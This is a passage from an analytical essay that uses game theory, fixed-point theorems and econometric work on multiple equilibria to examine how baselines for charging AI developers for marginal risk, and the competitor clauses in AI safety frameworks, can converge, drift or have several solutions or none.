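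With the squared penalty, suppose the two developers start at 4 and 10 and each responds to the other's latest choice. They move to 7 and 7, then to 5.5 and 8.5, then to 6.25 and 7.75. Each move overshoots the solution of 6 and 8 but halves the distance to it. The developers don't need to know the solution or understand the whole system to get there.

Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction because it brings any two starting points closer together. Suppose one analyst guesses that both developers will take no risk and another guesses that both will take 8 units. Their guesses are 4 units apart after one round of adjustment and less than 0.01 units apart after ten.

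This also proves that there cannot be two solutions. If there were, a round of adjustment would leave both where they were, so the distance between them would stay the same. But each round halves every distance, so that distance must be zero. A solution must exist because each adjustment is half the size of the one before, so the developers' positions approach fixed values. Stefan Banach proved the general theorem in 1922. It applies even when the rules are not straight lines, as long as each round shrinks every distance by at least some fixed proportion.

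A stronger squared penalty brings k closer to 1, but k never reaches 1. With a penalty nine times as strong, k is 0.9, and the developers settle at about 6.84 and 7.16. There is still only one solution, but they take much longer to reach it because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance.

The number of rivals can matter more than the strength of any single response. If a developer responds to the average of its rivals, k still only has to stay between −1 and 1. But if it adds k units for every unit any rival adds, its responses add up. With ten developers, each has nine rivals, so k would have to be below one ninth for the same guarantee.

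At k = 1 the formula divides by zero. The first rule then requires r₁ − r₂ to equal c₁, and the second requires it to equal −c₂, so no pair of risk levels satisfies both unless c₁ + c₂ = 0. For example, two developers might each promise to stay one unit safer than the other. If they tried to keep their promises, they would become safer each round until they could go no further, and the regulator would still have no baseline. If each instead insisted on taking one unit more risk than the other, their risk levels would rise in the same way.

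If c₁ + c₂ = 0, there are infinitely many solutions. When one developer always takes one unit more risk than the other, and the other always takes one unit less, risk levels of 3 and 4 are a solution, and so are 30 and 31. When each copies the other, as in the circular definition where my baseline is what you would do and yours is what I would do, any pair of equal levels is a solution.

When k is greater than 1, the equations again have exactly one solution, but it is usually useless. With constants of 2 and 5 and k = 2, for example, the solution is risk levels of −4 and −3. Real developers would start from positive levels and move further from this solution with every round.

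### The same circle in measurement

To find out whether developers follow each other, a regulator would have to estimate k from their behaviour. This is hard because developers may behave similarly without following each other. Economists and sociologists have the same difficulty when they study people. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, starts by observing that people in the same group tend to behave similarly. They may influence each other, or they may be alike for other reasons. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, uses the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling from behaviour whether a group's average influences its members.

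An earlier version of that article, a working paper by Manski (1991), contains almost the same equations as the two-developer model. A person's expected behaviour is β times the average behaviour of the group, plus the effect of the person's own characteristics. Averaging over the group gives

group average = average effect of characteristics / (1 − β)

The equation has exactly one solution if β is not 1. At β = 1 it normally has none, but if the characteristics have no effect, every average satisfies it. When people respond to the group's earlier behaviour and the group's make-up does not change, the group has a single stable equilibrium if β is between −1 and 1. β therefore has the same role as k.

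The name comes from an image in the working paper, which compares the average to a blurred reflection of the group's behaviour. The researcher tries to work out whether the members' individual behaviour depends on that reflection. If the members' characteristics fully determine the average, the average may add no information about how they influence each other.

This has direct consequences for counterfactual charges. Suppose two identical developers are under commercial pressure of 3 units, and a regulator observes that each takes 6 units of risk. There are at least two explanations:

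- Each developer takes 2 units of risk for every unit of pressure and ignores its rival.
- Each takes 1 unit of risk for every unit of pressure and adds half of its rival's risk.

Both explanations predict 6 and 6, and both predict that the developers' risk will double if the pressure doubles, so no number of such observations would distinguish them. But if one developer left, the other would stay at 6 under the first explanation and fall to 3 under the second. The departing developer would therefore have added 6 units of risk under the first and 9 under the second. The regulator needs this number for a responding-rival baseline but can't get it from the developers' past conduct.

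Manski gives a similar warning about schools. If pupils influence each other, a better teaching method helps each pupil both directly and through their classmates. A model that attributes classmates' similar results to their backgrounds can fit the existing data equally well but will mispredict the new method's effect.

Having a single solution can make social influence harder to measure. Manski notes that when a group could settle at several levels, differences between otherwise similar groups may reveal something about social influence. Under a rule that always produces the same outcome from the same conditions, such differences don't arise.

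Researchers can get around the reflection problem, but only with extra information. According to Cohen-Cole (2004), the problem disappears in a more general model in which people respond to several groups, including ones they do not belong to. Developers that watched different sets of rivals might provide some of the variation in groups that this model needs. However, Manski shows that researchers cannot work out from behaviour alone whom people compare themselves with. Anthropic's policy refers to "relevant competitors" but does not list them.

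Timing might also help show whether one developer influenced another. If one developer relaxed a safeguard in March and another did so in June, the second might have been following the first. But Manski points out that studies that rely on timing usually have no evidence for the delay they assume. The second developer could have made its decision in February for its own reasons.

Manski concludes that researchers will still need experiments and people's own accounts of why they act as they do. A regulator can hardly assign rivals to AI developers at random, but it can ask developers for their reasons. This makes the disclosure rules in the safety frameworks more useful than they might seem. If OpenAI acknowledges that it has lowered a safeguard because of a rival, or Anthropic explains in a Risk Report how its competitors affected its assessment, outsiders learn something they might never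 learn from the companies' conduct alone. These accounts could be self-serving, since blaming a rival is more comfortable than admitting to commercial pressure.

### A model of the competitor clauses

The clauses in which developers reserve a right to relax their safeguards can be close to the troublesome case of k = 1. Suppose each developer has its own standard, a risk level of 2, and a clause that allows it to relax when a rival is more dangerous. It may go up to a margin d below its riskiest rival, but the clause never requires it to go below 2. If it always uses the whole permission, its risk level is whichever is higher:

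2, or the riskiest rival's level − d

Two developers with this clause share the market with an outsider that has no such policy and takes 7 units of risk. With a margin of 1, both developers raise their risk to 6 units. They cannot go higher, because the outsider stays at 7 and each of them must remain one unit safer.

Now the outsider reforms and moves to 2. The followers do not return to their own standard immediately, because each still sees the other at 6. They move to 5, then to 4, 3 and 2. The recovery takes four rounds, or four years if each round is a yearly policy review.

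The followers must eventually return to 2 because no other level is consistent. If the riskier of the two were above 2, it would have to be one unit below an even riskier developer, and there is none left. The margin rules out other solutions in this model, as a k below 1 did in the previous one.

With no margin, the followers match the outsider at 7. When the outsider reforms, each follower is still no more dangerous than its riskiest competitor, because the other follower is also at 7. Both therefore stay at 7 indefinitely. Any common level from 2 upwards would be equally stable, so the level they stay at depends on what the outsider did before it reformed.

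Mistaken estimates can do as much damage as an outsider. Suppose there is no outsider, both followers start at 2, and each overestimates the other's risk by 2 units. Each believes its rival is at 4 and relaxes to 3. At the next review, each believes its rival is at 5 and relaxes to 4. Their risk keeps rising by one unit a round, although neither was dangerous at the start.

| Review | Margin of 1, after the outsider reforms | No margin, after the outsider reforms | Margin of 1, no outsider, each overestimates its rival by 2 |
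|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| First | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Developers return to their own standard if they overestimate each other by less than the margin, and drift away from it if they overestimate each other by more. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than its rival but does not say by how much, so it could believe it was keeping its promise at every step of such a drift.

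Even unbiased errors can push developers towards more risk, because the clause compares each developer with the rival it estimates to be riskiest. Suppose a developer's estimate of any rival is equally likely to be 2 units too high or 2 units too low. With a single rival, the errors balance out on average. With three equally dangerous rivals, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one estimate is too high. On average, the highest estimate is 1.5 units above the truth, which is more than the margin.

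The followers' sudden move towards the outsider and their gradual drift match the two ways Williams and colleagues expect safety standards to erode. They report a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". In the model, the same clause can produce either pattern, and an accurate, sufficiently large margin would allow a recovery from the sudden move and prevent the drift.

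The error of 2 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how well developers judge one another. But the secrecy and commercial pressure described earlier are reasons to expect errors in this direction. Another is that, as Williams and colleagues observe, companies appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

### Conditions that the model leaves out

The model assumes that developers use a permission automatically and in full. They have a financial reason to, because safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. But a company may keep its safeguards because it values its reputation, worries about lawsuits or believes in its own standard, and none of the published clauses obliges it to relax them.

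The model includes only one of OpenAI's conditions, the promise to stay more protective than the rival. It leaves out the requirement that the rival's AI model have reached High or Critical capability, under which carelessness with a weaker one would not count. It also leaves out the duty to confirm the situation rigorously. If OpenAI could confirm it reliably, the error would be small and the drift would not start.

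The model's most important omission is the condition that relaxing must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Risks add up in the model, so a follower that moves from 2 to 6 raises the total by 4. A developer that applied the condition honestly would have to stay at 2. The clause makes sense only if the risks overlap so much that the follower's extra danger adds little to the total, for example because attackers would otherwise use the outsider's system. The model therefore describes developers that wrongly believe their risks overlap this much.

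OpenAI does not say which level of overall risk it would use for comparison. Suppose a meaningful increase is anything above 1 unit. If developers compare each step of the drift with the situation just before it, every step passes the test, but if they compare each step with their original standard, the second step fails.

Public acknowledgement would give rivals better information, which should reduce their errors, and it might prompt a government to intervene. But every other developer with a similar clause would also learn that one more competitor had lowered its safeguards.

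OpenAI's conditions may change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's earlier policy did not promise to stay safer than the rival, so it resembles the version without a margin. Its present policy does not fit the model well, because relaxation would not be automatic where the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it, and because the promise to match competitors that all have strong safety measures lowers risk.

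But errors would weaken this promise too. If Anthropic planned to take 6 units of risk and its only such competitor took 2, the promise would bring Anthropic down to 2. If Anthropic overestimated the competitor's risk by 2 units, it would stop at 4 and believe it had kept the promise. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty by promising to match competitors only "as far as we can tell".

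The model also sets no upper limit on the risk a developer may take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that each framework define the maximum risk its developer will accept and commit the developer to pausing if it cannot achieve the necessary controls. With a maximum of 4, the followers would stop at 4 even if the outsider remained at 7 or the followers kept misjudging each other. They could still underestimate their own risk, but a rival's conduct would no longer be a reason to exceed the limit.

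## How can one charging rule allow several outcomes, or none?

In the models so far, developers could adjust their risk in small steps. But many decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to release a system. For these decisions, even a charge that exactly matches the damage each developer adds can lead to opposite outcomes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers are each deciding whether to proceed with a dangerous system. The expected damage is 10 whether one or both proceed, because the second system makes nothing possible that the first did not. Proceeding is worth 3 to each developer. A regulator charges each one for the damage it adds, using the fixed-rival baseline.

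| | Rival proceeds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer proceeds | gains 3, pays 0, keeps 3 | gains 3, pays 10, loses 7 |
| Developer holds back | 0 | 0 |

If a developer's rival proceeds, the developer adds no damage by proceeding and owes nothing, so it proceeds too. If the rival holds back, the developer would cause all the damage by proceeding and owe 10, so it also holds back. The rule therefore has two equilibria, one in which both developers proceed and one in which neither does. The second is better for society, because two developers that proceed gain 6 in total and cause damage of 10.

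The regulator collects nothing in either case, so its accounts look the same whether the expected damage is 10 or zero. If a developer asks in advance what it would owe for proceeding, the regulator could correctly answer "nothing" or "10", and the rule doesn't determine which. A gross charge avoids this problem because each developer would owe 10 whatever the other did, and neither would proceed.

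There are two equilibria as long as the second system adds damage of less than 3, so the two systems' risks do not have to overlap completely. If the second system added 2, for example, a developer whose rival proceeds would pay 2 and still keep 1. If it adds more than 3, as it would if the two systems posed largely independent risks of 10, the only equilibrium is "neither proceeds".

There is a third equilibrium if developers can leave the decision to chance. Let p be the probability that the rival proceeds. A developer that proceeds gains 3 and pays 10 with probability 1 − p, so its expected profit is

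3 − 10 × (1 − p) = 10p − 7

This is zero when p is 0.7, so if each developer proceeds with that probability, neither can do better by changing its own. The chance that at least one proceeds is then 91%, and the expected damage is 9.1. This probability is also a tipping point, because a developer should proceed with certainty if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than that to proceed, and hold back with certainty if it thinks its rival is slightly less likely to.

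The developers could also aim for different equilibria. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) calls a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that each player can take its strategy from a different equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. This game is not solvable in that sense, because if one developer expects both to proceed and the other expects neither to, the first proceeds alone and pays 10 for a gain of 3.

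### Whiff and Poof

Moral philosophers have studied almost the same game. Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, tests it on two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence the other's choice. The state of the world is worth:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
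|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each has acted rightly, because not pushing would have made the result worse. If neither pushes, each has also acted rightly, because pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. Everyone satisfies act-utilitarianism in both cases, but the second result is 4 units worse than the first. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" because knowing that everyone satisfies it is not enough to work out what they did or how good the result was.

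Under the counterfactual charge, a developer that maximises its profit makes the choice an act-utilitarian would make in its place. This is because when a developer changes its decision, its profit after the charge changes by exactly as much as the developers' total gains minus the damage. That total is 0 if neither developer proceeds, −4 if both do and −7 if only one does.

Regan also argues that the best joint result is always among those in which everyone acts rightly. Likewise, the charge always allows the best outcome, provided that it covers the full damage and that the developers' gains count as benefits to society. If a developer could increase its profit by departing from that outcome, it would increase the net benefit to society by the same amount, so the outcome would not have been the best. The charge can also allow worse outcomes.

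The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational, well-meaning and well-informed agents in such a case would find the best combination, since they are on the same side. Regan replies that this may be obvious, but act-utilitarianism does not explain why, since it implies that Whiff ought not to push if Poof in fact does not. Mackie's argument is even weaker for AI developers. Each earns 3 if both proceed and nothing if neither does, so the equilibrium that is obviously best for them is the worse one for everyone else.

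Another response is to divide the consequences among everyone who contributed. If the regulator split the damage of 10 equally between the developers that proceed, each would owe at least 5, so neither would proceed. But Regan shows that sharing can lead people to make the wrong choice. In one of his examples, 60 people are enough to produce a benefit of 110 units, and 99 are already taking part. A hundredth person would add nothing by joining, but he would get credit for 1.1 units, which is more than the 1 unit he could produce elsewhere. Sharing the damage has a similar flaw. If a foreign developer outside the regulator's reach were certain to proceed, a domestic one would still owe 5 if it proceeded, so it would give up a gain of 3 without reducing the damage.

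In Regan's own solution, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. Jonathan Harrison had earlier dismissed a similar idea as circular or self-contradictory. The worry is serious because each agent may be willing to cooperate only with agents who are willing to cooperate. Regan devotes two chapters to showing that the idea is logically sound. More recently, Hayward argues in *Doing Our "Best"?* that utilitarians need both individual reasons and "team-reasons", because altruists who follow only individual reasons often do worse together. A counterfactual charge supplies only individual reasons, so developers would need something else, such as an agreement, to act as a team.

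### The strictest and the laxest solution

In the two-developer game, each developer is more willing to proceed when its rival is more likely to. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that rules of this type always have at least one solution. When there are several, his theorem also implies that both developers are at their most cautious in one of them and at their least cautious in another.

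His theorem concerns increasing functions on a complete lattice, which is an ordered set where every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. According to Uhl's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, one example is the set of all lists of n numbers, each between a fixed minimum and maximum. Each number could be one developer's level of risk. One list is lower than another if at least one developer takes less risk in it and none takes more. A rule is increasing if a higher list never leads to a lower response from any developer.

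Any such rule has a strictest solution, in which every developer takes the least risk it takes in any solution, and a laxest one, in which every developer takes the most. The two solutions may be the same, as they were when each developer followed its rival only halfway.

If there are finitely many risk levels, we can find the strictest solution by starting every developer at the minimum and applying the rule repeatedly. In the first round, the levels can only rise or stay the same. The same is true of every later round, because higher levels never lead to lower responses. The levels also never exceed those in any solution. They start at or below it, so the response to them is no higher than the response to the solution, which is the solution itself. Because there are finitely many levels, they eventually stop rising, and the result is the strictest solution. Starting with everyone at the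 maximum leads to the laxest one in the same way.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot point out that this procedure needs an extra condition on a continuous scale. Roughly, the rule must not jump at the point the rising levels approach. Tarski's proof defines the strictest solution directly, without rounds of adjustment, so it also covers rules that jump.

The theorem suggests a way to interpret the change in Anthropic's policy. The policy used to start with demanding safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts lower and tightens if rivals are strict. Suppose that two developers each use strict safeguards if the other does and weak ones otherwise. Then "both strict" and "both weak" are both solutions, and developers who start at either one have no reason to leave it. The same condition can therefore lead to the strictest solution or the laxest, depending on where the developers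 start.

The real policies fit this interpretation only loosely. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* stresses that the old policy gave Anthropic a right to relax its safeguards if its rivals were lax. The rule in the example is automatic. The new policy also lets Anthropic follow its own less demanding plans when evidence about rivals is lacking, whereas the old one kept the strict safeguards in place.

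The starting point also stops mattering if a third developer is always weak and the others respond to their laxest rival, because everyone then ends up weak under either policy. This is close to the situation that Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, the change does little harm in this model, but if they would have stayed strict as long as it did, the change could move the whole industry to the laxer solution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could enable a collective weakening of standards. It also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Such wording makes Tarski's theorem hard to apply, because the theorem requires a definite response to every situation.

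### A fee on whoever is riskiest

Some rules have no solution, even when they look reasonable. Suppose each of two developers earns 10r from a risk level r, which it sets between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. To discourage developers from being the riskiest, the regulator charges a fee of 6 to any developer whose risk is at or above its rival's.

A developer has two sensible options. It can take one step less risk than its rival and avoid the fee, or it can take the maximum risk and pay the fee, which leaves it with 10 − 6 = 4.

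| Rival's risk | Profit from going one step lower | Profit from going to 1 and paying | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 or 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |

If one developer starts at 1, the other chooses 0.9. The first then moves to 0.8, the other to 0.7, and so on, so the fee appears to work at first. Once one developer reaches 0.5, the other earns just as much by paying the fee and returning to 1 as by undercutting again. Once one reaches 0.4, the other earns more by returning to 1. The developer at 0.4 can then rise to 0.9, and the undercutting starts again.

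No pair of risk levels would end the cycle. In any pair, at least one developer is at or above the other and must pay the fee, and a developer that pays might as well take the maximum risk, 1. Its rival's best response is 0.9, but the first developer would then rather move to 0.8. A regulator that set the baseline from the rival's current conduct would therefore get a different baseline each time it checked.

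A small change to the rule's wording reverses the problem. Suppose only the strictly riskier developer pays, so neither pays if their levels are equal. A developer can then avoid the fee by matching its rival, which is worthwhile as long as the rival's level is at least 0.4. Each of the seven common levels from 0.4 to 1.0 is therefore an equilibrium. Total risk ranges from 0.8 to 2 across these equilibria, and neither developer pays the fee in any of them.

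A larger fee would not remove the laxest equilibrium, where both developers stay at 1 and each earns 10 and owes nothing. With a fee of 8, a developer that pays keeps only 2, so the stricter common levels of 0.2 and 0.3 also become equilibria, but the higher fee does not make them any more profitable for the developers.

### The conditions for a solution

Fixed-point theorems show when a rule must have a solution. L. E. J. Brouwer proved the best-known one in the early twentieth century. When the rule takes and returns a single number between 0 and 1, its graph is a line across a square, from the left edge to the right. A solution is any point where the line meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because the response there equals the original number. The line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal if it has no breaks.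 Brouwer's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions, as long as the rule is continuous and the set of possible values is closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

A developer may have several equally good responses to its rivals' conduct. In 1941, Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to rules that return a set of answers. Each set must be convex, and the rule must have a "closed graph", which means that if the conduct and the responses to it both approach limits, the limiting response is a valid response to the limiting conduct. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, applied Kakutani's theorem to games, using the continuity of the players' payoffs to show that the graph is closed.

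The fee on the riskiest developer breaks these conditions. With steps of 0.1, the possible risk levels are separate points, so they do not form a convex set. Allowing every level in between would fix that, but the payoff would still jump, because a developer just below its rival pays nothing and one level with it pays 6. The developer would have no best way to undercut, since it could always gain by moving slightly closer to its rival without drawing level. The set of best responses isn't convex either. Against a rival at 0.5, both 0.4 and 1.0 earn 4 on the grid, but 0.7, which lies between them, earns only 1. Tarski's theorem doesn't help because a developer's best response can fall as its rival's risk rises. It is 1 against a rival at 0.4 and 0.5 against a rival at 0.6.

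Nash solved the problem by letting players choose a probability for each action instead of choosing a single action. Probabilities have no gaps between them, and expected payoffs change smoothly with them. His 1951 article shows that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium of this kind. The proof adjusts each player's probabilities by raising those of actions that would do better than the player's current mix. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a point where this adjustment changes nothing, which means no action would do better than the player's mix.

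The fee has only one such equilibrium in which both developers behave alike. Each chooses its risk level by rolling a fair die with the faces 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. A developer at 0.5 earns 5 and has a one in six chance of paying the fee, so it keeps 4 on average. At 0.8 it earns 8 and has a four in six chance of paying, so it also keeps 4 on average. All six levels give this same average, so neither developer has a reason to prefer one. Each developer's average risk is 0.75.

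### Can a baseline be random?

A regulator could get a definite number by setting the baseline at 0.75, but it would probably not want to defend that number to a company that had to pay the charge. AI developers don't choose their safeguards at random, and a rival's actual level could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

Mixed equilibria can be defended without assuming that anybody randomises. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that they can describe players who make definite decisions based on private information, such as their own costs, so that their conduct only looks random to others. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how economists have applied this idea to models where firms decide whether to enter or leave a market. Such models may have no equilibrium without randomisation, so Doraszelski and Satterthwaite proposed giving each firm private information, which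 ensures that an equilibrium exists and avoids the difficult calculation of a mixed one. A baseline could be built on the same principle, but the regulator would have to know the probability distribution of each developer's private costs, and developers would have an interest in misleading it.

In a mixed equilibrium, a higher charge can also appear to make developers more reckless. In the game with two interchangeable developers, suppose the regulator doubles the charge from 10 to 20 for every 10 units of added damage. Proceeding then breaks even when 3 = 20 × (1 − p), so the equilibrium probability of proceeding rises from 0.7 to 0.85. This happens because each developer's probability has to keep the other indifferent, and a developer facing a higher charge is indifferent only if its rival is more likely to proceed. Similarly, if proceeding became worth 5 to one developer under the original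 charge, its own probability would stay at 0.7 and its rival's would fall to 0.5. A regulator that used these probabilities as a forecast would therefore misjudge the effect of its policy.

A mixed equilibrium is also different from uncertainty about which equilibrium will occur. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) makes this distinction in general terms. If a regulator thinks "both proceed" and "neither proceeds" are equally likely, it expects damage of 5 and is sure that no developer will proceed alone. In the mixed equilibrium, it expects damage of 9.1, and there is a 42% chance that exactly one developer proceeds and pays 10.

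Excluding randomisation altogether would still be a mistake. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) notes that games with no equilibrium in definite actions are fairly easy to construct when there are more than two possible entrants and they affect each other unequally. Even if current conduct fits such an equilibrium, the counterfactual might not have one. This is a particular problem for a responding-rival baseline, because the regulator has to describe the industry with one developer missing.

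### Predicting which equilibrium will occur

One way to choose between equilibria is risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in their 1988 book. It compares how much each player would lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. If neither of the interchangeable developers is proceeding, one that proceeds alone loses 7. If both are proceeding, one that holds back alone loses 3. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 49 for "neither proceeds" and 9 for "both proceed", so "neither proceeds" is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which each developer does what it would do if it thought its rival was equally likely to proceed or hold back. By proceeding, it would gain 3 and face an expected charge of 5, so it would hold back.

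Nash's 1951 article contains some early evidence for this kind of prediction. One of its examples has two equilibria without randomisation, and Nash reports that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them. Risk dominance would select the same one, because there the two players would lose 5 and 6 by departing alone, compared with 3 and 2 in the other. But Nash gives no details of the tests, and a single example is weak evidence.

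Another approach, the theory of global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, drops the assumption that everyone knows the payoffs exactly. Suppose each developer sees only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of what proceeding is worth, and the true value could be anything from less than zero to more than 10.

- A developer with an estimate below zero never proceeds.
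- A developer with an estimate just above zero thinks there is about a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is below zero. It therefore expects to pay at least 5 and also holds back.
- The same reasoning applies to slightly higher estimates, and it continues until the estimate reaches 5.
- A developer with an estimate above 10 always proceeds, and similar reasoning leads downwards from 10 to 5.

Only one outcome remains, in which each developer proceeds if its estimate is above 5. When proceeding is really worth 3, both hold back. The developers' combined gain also equals the damage at 5, so in this game they make the choice that is best for society.

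However, this result depends on each developer's doubts about its rival, which may not last. If a developer publicly commits to a release date, its rival no longer has to guess and will also proceed. If one developer decides first and the regulator calculates the charges only after both have decided, the first developer can foresee that its rival will follow and that neither will owe anything, so it proceeds. If the regulator bills the first developer immediately, that developer owes 10 and holds back. The date of the assessment can therefore matter as much as the formula. The regulator could also remove the bad equilibrium by charging each developer against what its rival would do alone, which is to hold back.

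For the same game, risk dominance and global games predict no damage, whereas a model with a publicly committed first mover predicts damage of 10. A regulator could choose the method that seems most realistic, but that choice would determine the size of the bill, and a developer could reasonably challenge the choice.

### Economists' experience with several solutions or none

Economists who study competition have dealt with the same difficulty in real data. *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (2020) uses the example of a model by Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. Each firm's profit depends on its own characteristics, on factors the researcher cannot see, and on whether the other firm enters. If either firm would earn 2 by entering alone but each would lose 1 if both entered, there are two equilibria without randomisation,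 each with a different firm entering alone.

Researchers can predict from the model that exactly one firm will enter, but not which one. Bresnahan and Reiss used the number of firms in this way. The same approach fails for interchangeable AI developers. Firms in a small market discourage each other from entering, whereas the developers encourage each other to proceed, because each one's presence reduces the other's charge. The number that proceed is therefore either zero or two. Chesher and Rosen (2020), in *Structural modeling of simultaneous discrete choice*, show that when each side encourages the other, the model gives a single prediction for the difference between their choices but not for the sum. The regulator can therefore be confident that both developers will make the same choice, but it can't predict how many will proceed, which it needs to know to estimate the total risk.

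Chesher and Rosen call a model incomplete if it allows several outcomes in some situations, and incoherent if in some it allows none. They follow Tamer (2003), whose *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* separated the two problems. A two-firm model can be incoherent when one firm's action encourages the other to act, but the other's action discourages the first. For example, suppose one AI developer wants to release a system if and only if its rival does, to avoid losing customers. If the rival wants to release its own if and only if it will have the market to itself, no pair of decisions satisfies both developers.

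Real companies always do something, so a researcher whose model is incoherent has to change or add to it. Chesher and Rosen list several options, including restrictions that rule out the problem and a mechanism that supplies an outcome whenever the model has none. Unlike a researcher, a regulator can rewrite the rule itself. But replacing "at or above" with "above" in the fee turned a rule with no solution into one with seven, so the regulator would have to check that a rewrite hadn't replaced one problem with the other.

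Researchers can also replace equilibrium with a weaker assumption. *Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* considers one called level-2 rationality, under which each player responds sensibly to a rival that is itself responding sensibly to something. With the fee on the riskiest developer, this assumption rules out every risk level below 0.4, since a developer can always earn 4 by choosing a risk of 1 and paying the fee. Each developer's risk must then lie between 0.4 and 1, whereas ordinary equilibrium gives no answer.

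*Econometric Modeling of Interdependent Discrete Choice* describes the main solutions for incomplete models. Researchers can specify how firms choose between equilibria, focus on the number of firms, or assume that firms commit one after another. The paper adds that the evidence sometimes does not support these assumptions. The alternative is partial identification, in which researchers accept that several outcomes are possible and estimate a range of values consistent with the data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Tamer, and later Ciliberto and Tamer, with greatly extending this approach to games. More recently, *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) treats the choice between equilibria as unknown, and *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) places no restriction on it in an entry game with two pure-strategy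 equilibria and one in mixed strategies.

This caution makes the results less precise. Chesher and Rosen reanalysed two earlier studies, one of airlines' decisions to serve 7,882 US routes and one of motels at 492 rural highway exits. When they relaxed the assumptions about equilibrium selection and unobserved factors, the confidence intervals became much wider. They could still tell whether competitors encouraged or discouraged each other, but they were much less sure how strongly.

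A regulator that took the same approach to the two interchangeable developers would have to report that the expected damage and the charge for proceeding each lie between 0 and 10. It could narrow these ranges if it knew how developers had behaved in similar situations. But airlines make their decisions on thousands of routes, while a handful of frontier AI developers compete in largely a single market, so their past conduct provides very little evidence of which equilibrium they tend to reach.

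## What if the baseline depends on a charge that has not been set?

The examples so far took the rate of the charge as given, but a real regulator would have to choose it. If the regulator bases the rate on how far a developer's risk exceeds that of its rivals, the rate and the baseline depend on each other, because the rivals pay the charge too.

Take a developer with a risk level of 9. It has already built its system, so the charge won't change that level this year. Its rivals take an average of 10 − 2t units of risk when the rate is t. (These numbers are invented too.) The developer's excess is

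9 − (10 − 2t) = 2t − 1

At a rate of zero, the rivals take 10 units, so the developer is 1 unit below the baseline and qualifies for a credit. At a rate of 3, they take 4 units, so the developer is 5 units above the baseline and has to pay. If the regulator introduced a rate of 3 and used the rivals' earlier conduct as the baseline, it would pay the developer 3. If the regulator used their new conduct, it would charge the developer 15.

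The excess grows with the rate because the rivals become safer and the developer doesn't. A regulator that takes a large excess as a sign that its rate is too low will raise the rate and then find an even larger excess. Suppose it sets the rate by the rule

t = 1 + g × excess

where g describes how strongly it reacts.

| g | Rates if the regulator starts at 1 | Rate that satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|
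| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.375, 1.4375 … | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 … | none |
| 0.75 | 1, 1.75, 2.875, 4.5625 … | −0.5 |

Each extra unit on the rate adds 2 units to the excess, which adds 2g to the next rate. 2g therefore has the same role as k in the model of two developers that follow each other. With a g of 0.25, every step halves the distance between the rate and 1.5. At a rate of 1.5, the rivals take 7 units, and the developer pays 3 for being 2 units above them. With a g of 0.5, every new rate is 0.5 higher than the one before. With a g of 0.75, the only rate that would stay the same from one step to the next is negative, which would reward developers for taking risks. A regulator that starts at 1 moves further from that rate with every step.

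If the developer also cut its risk by 2 units for every unit of the rate, the excess would be −1 whatever the rate, and the circularity would disappear. The problem therefore arises because some developers respond more strongly to the charge than others.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social scientists faced a similar problem when they asked whether a public forecast can be correct if the people it describes will read it. A forecaster who allows for the readers' reaction has to publish a different forecast, but the readers will react to that one too, and so on without end. According to Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), this regress originally led to the belief that correct public forecasts might be impossible in the social sciences.

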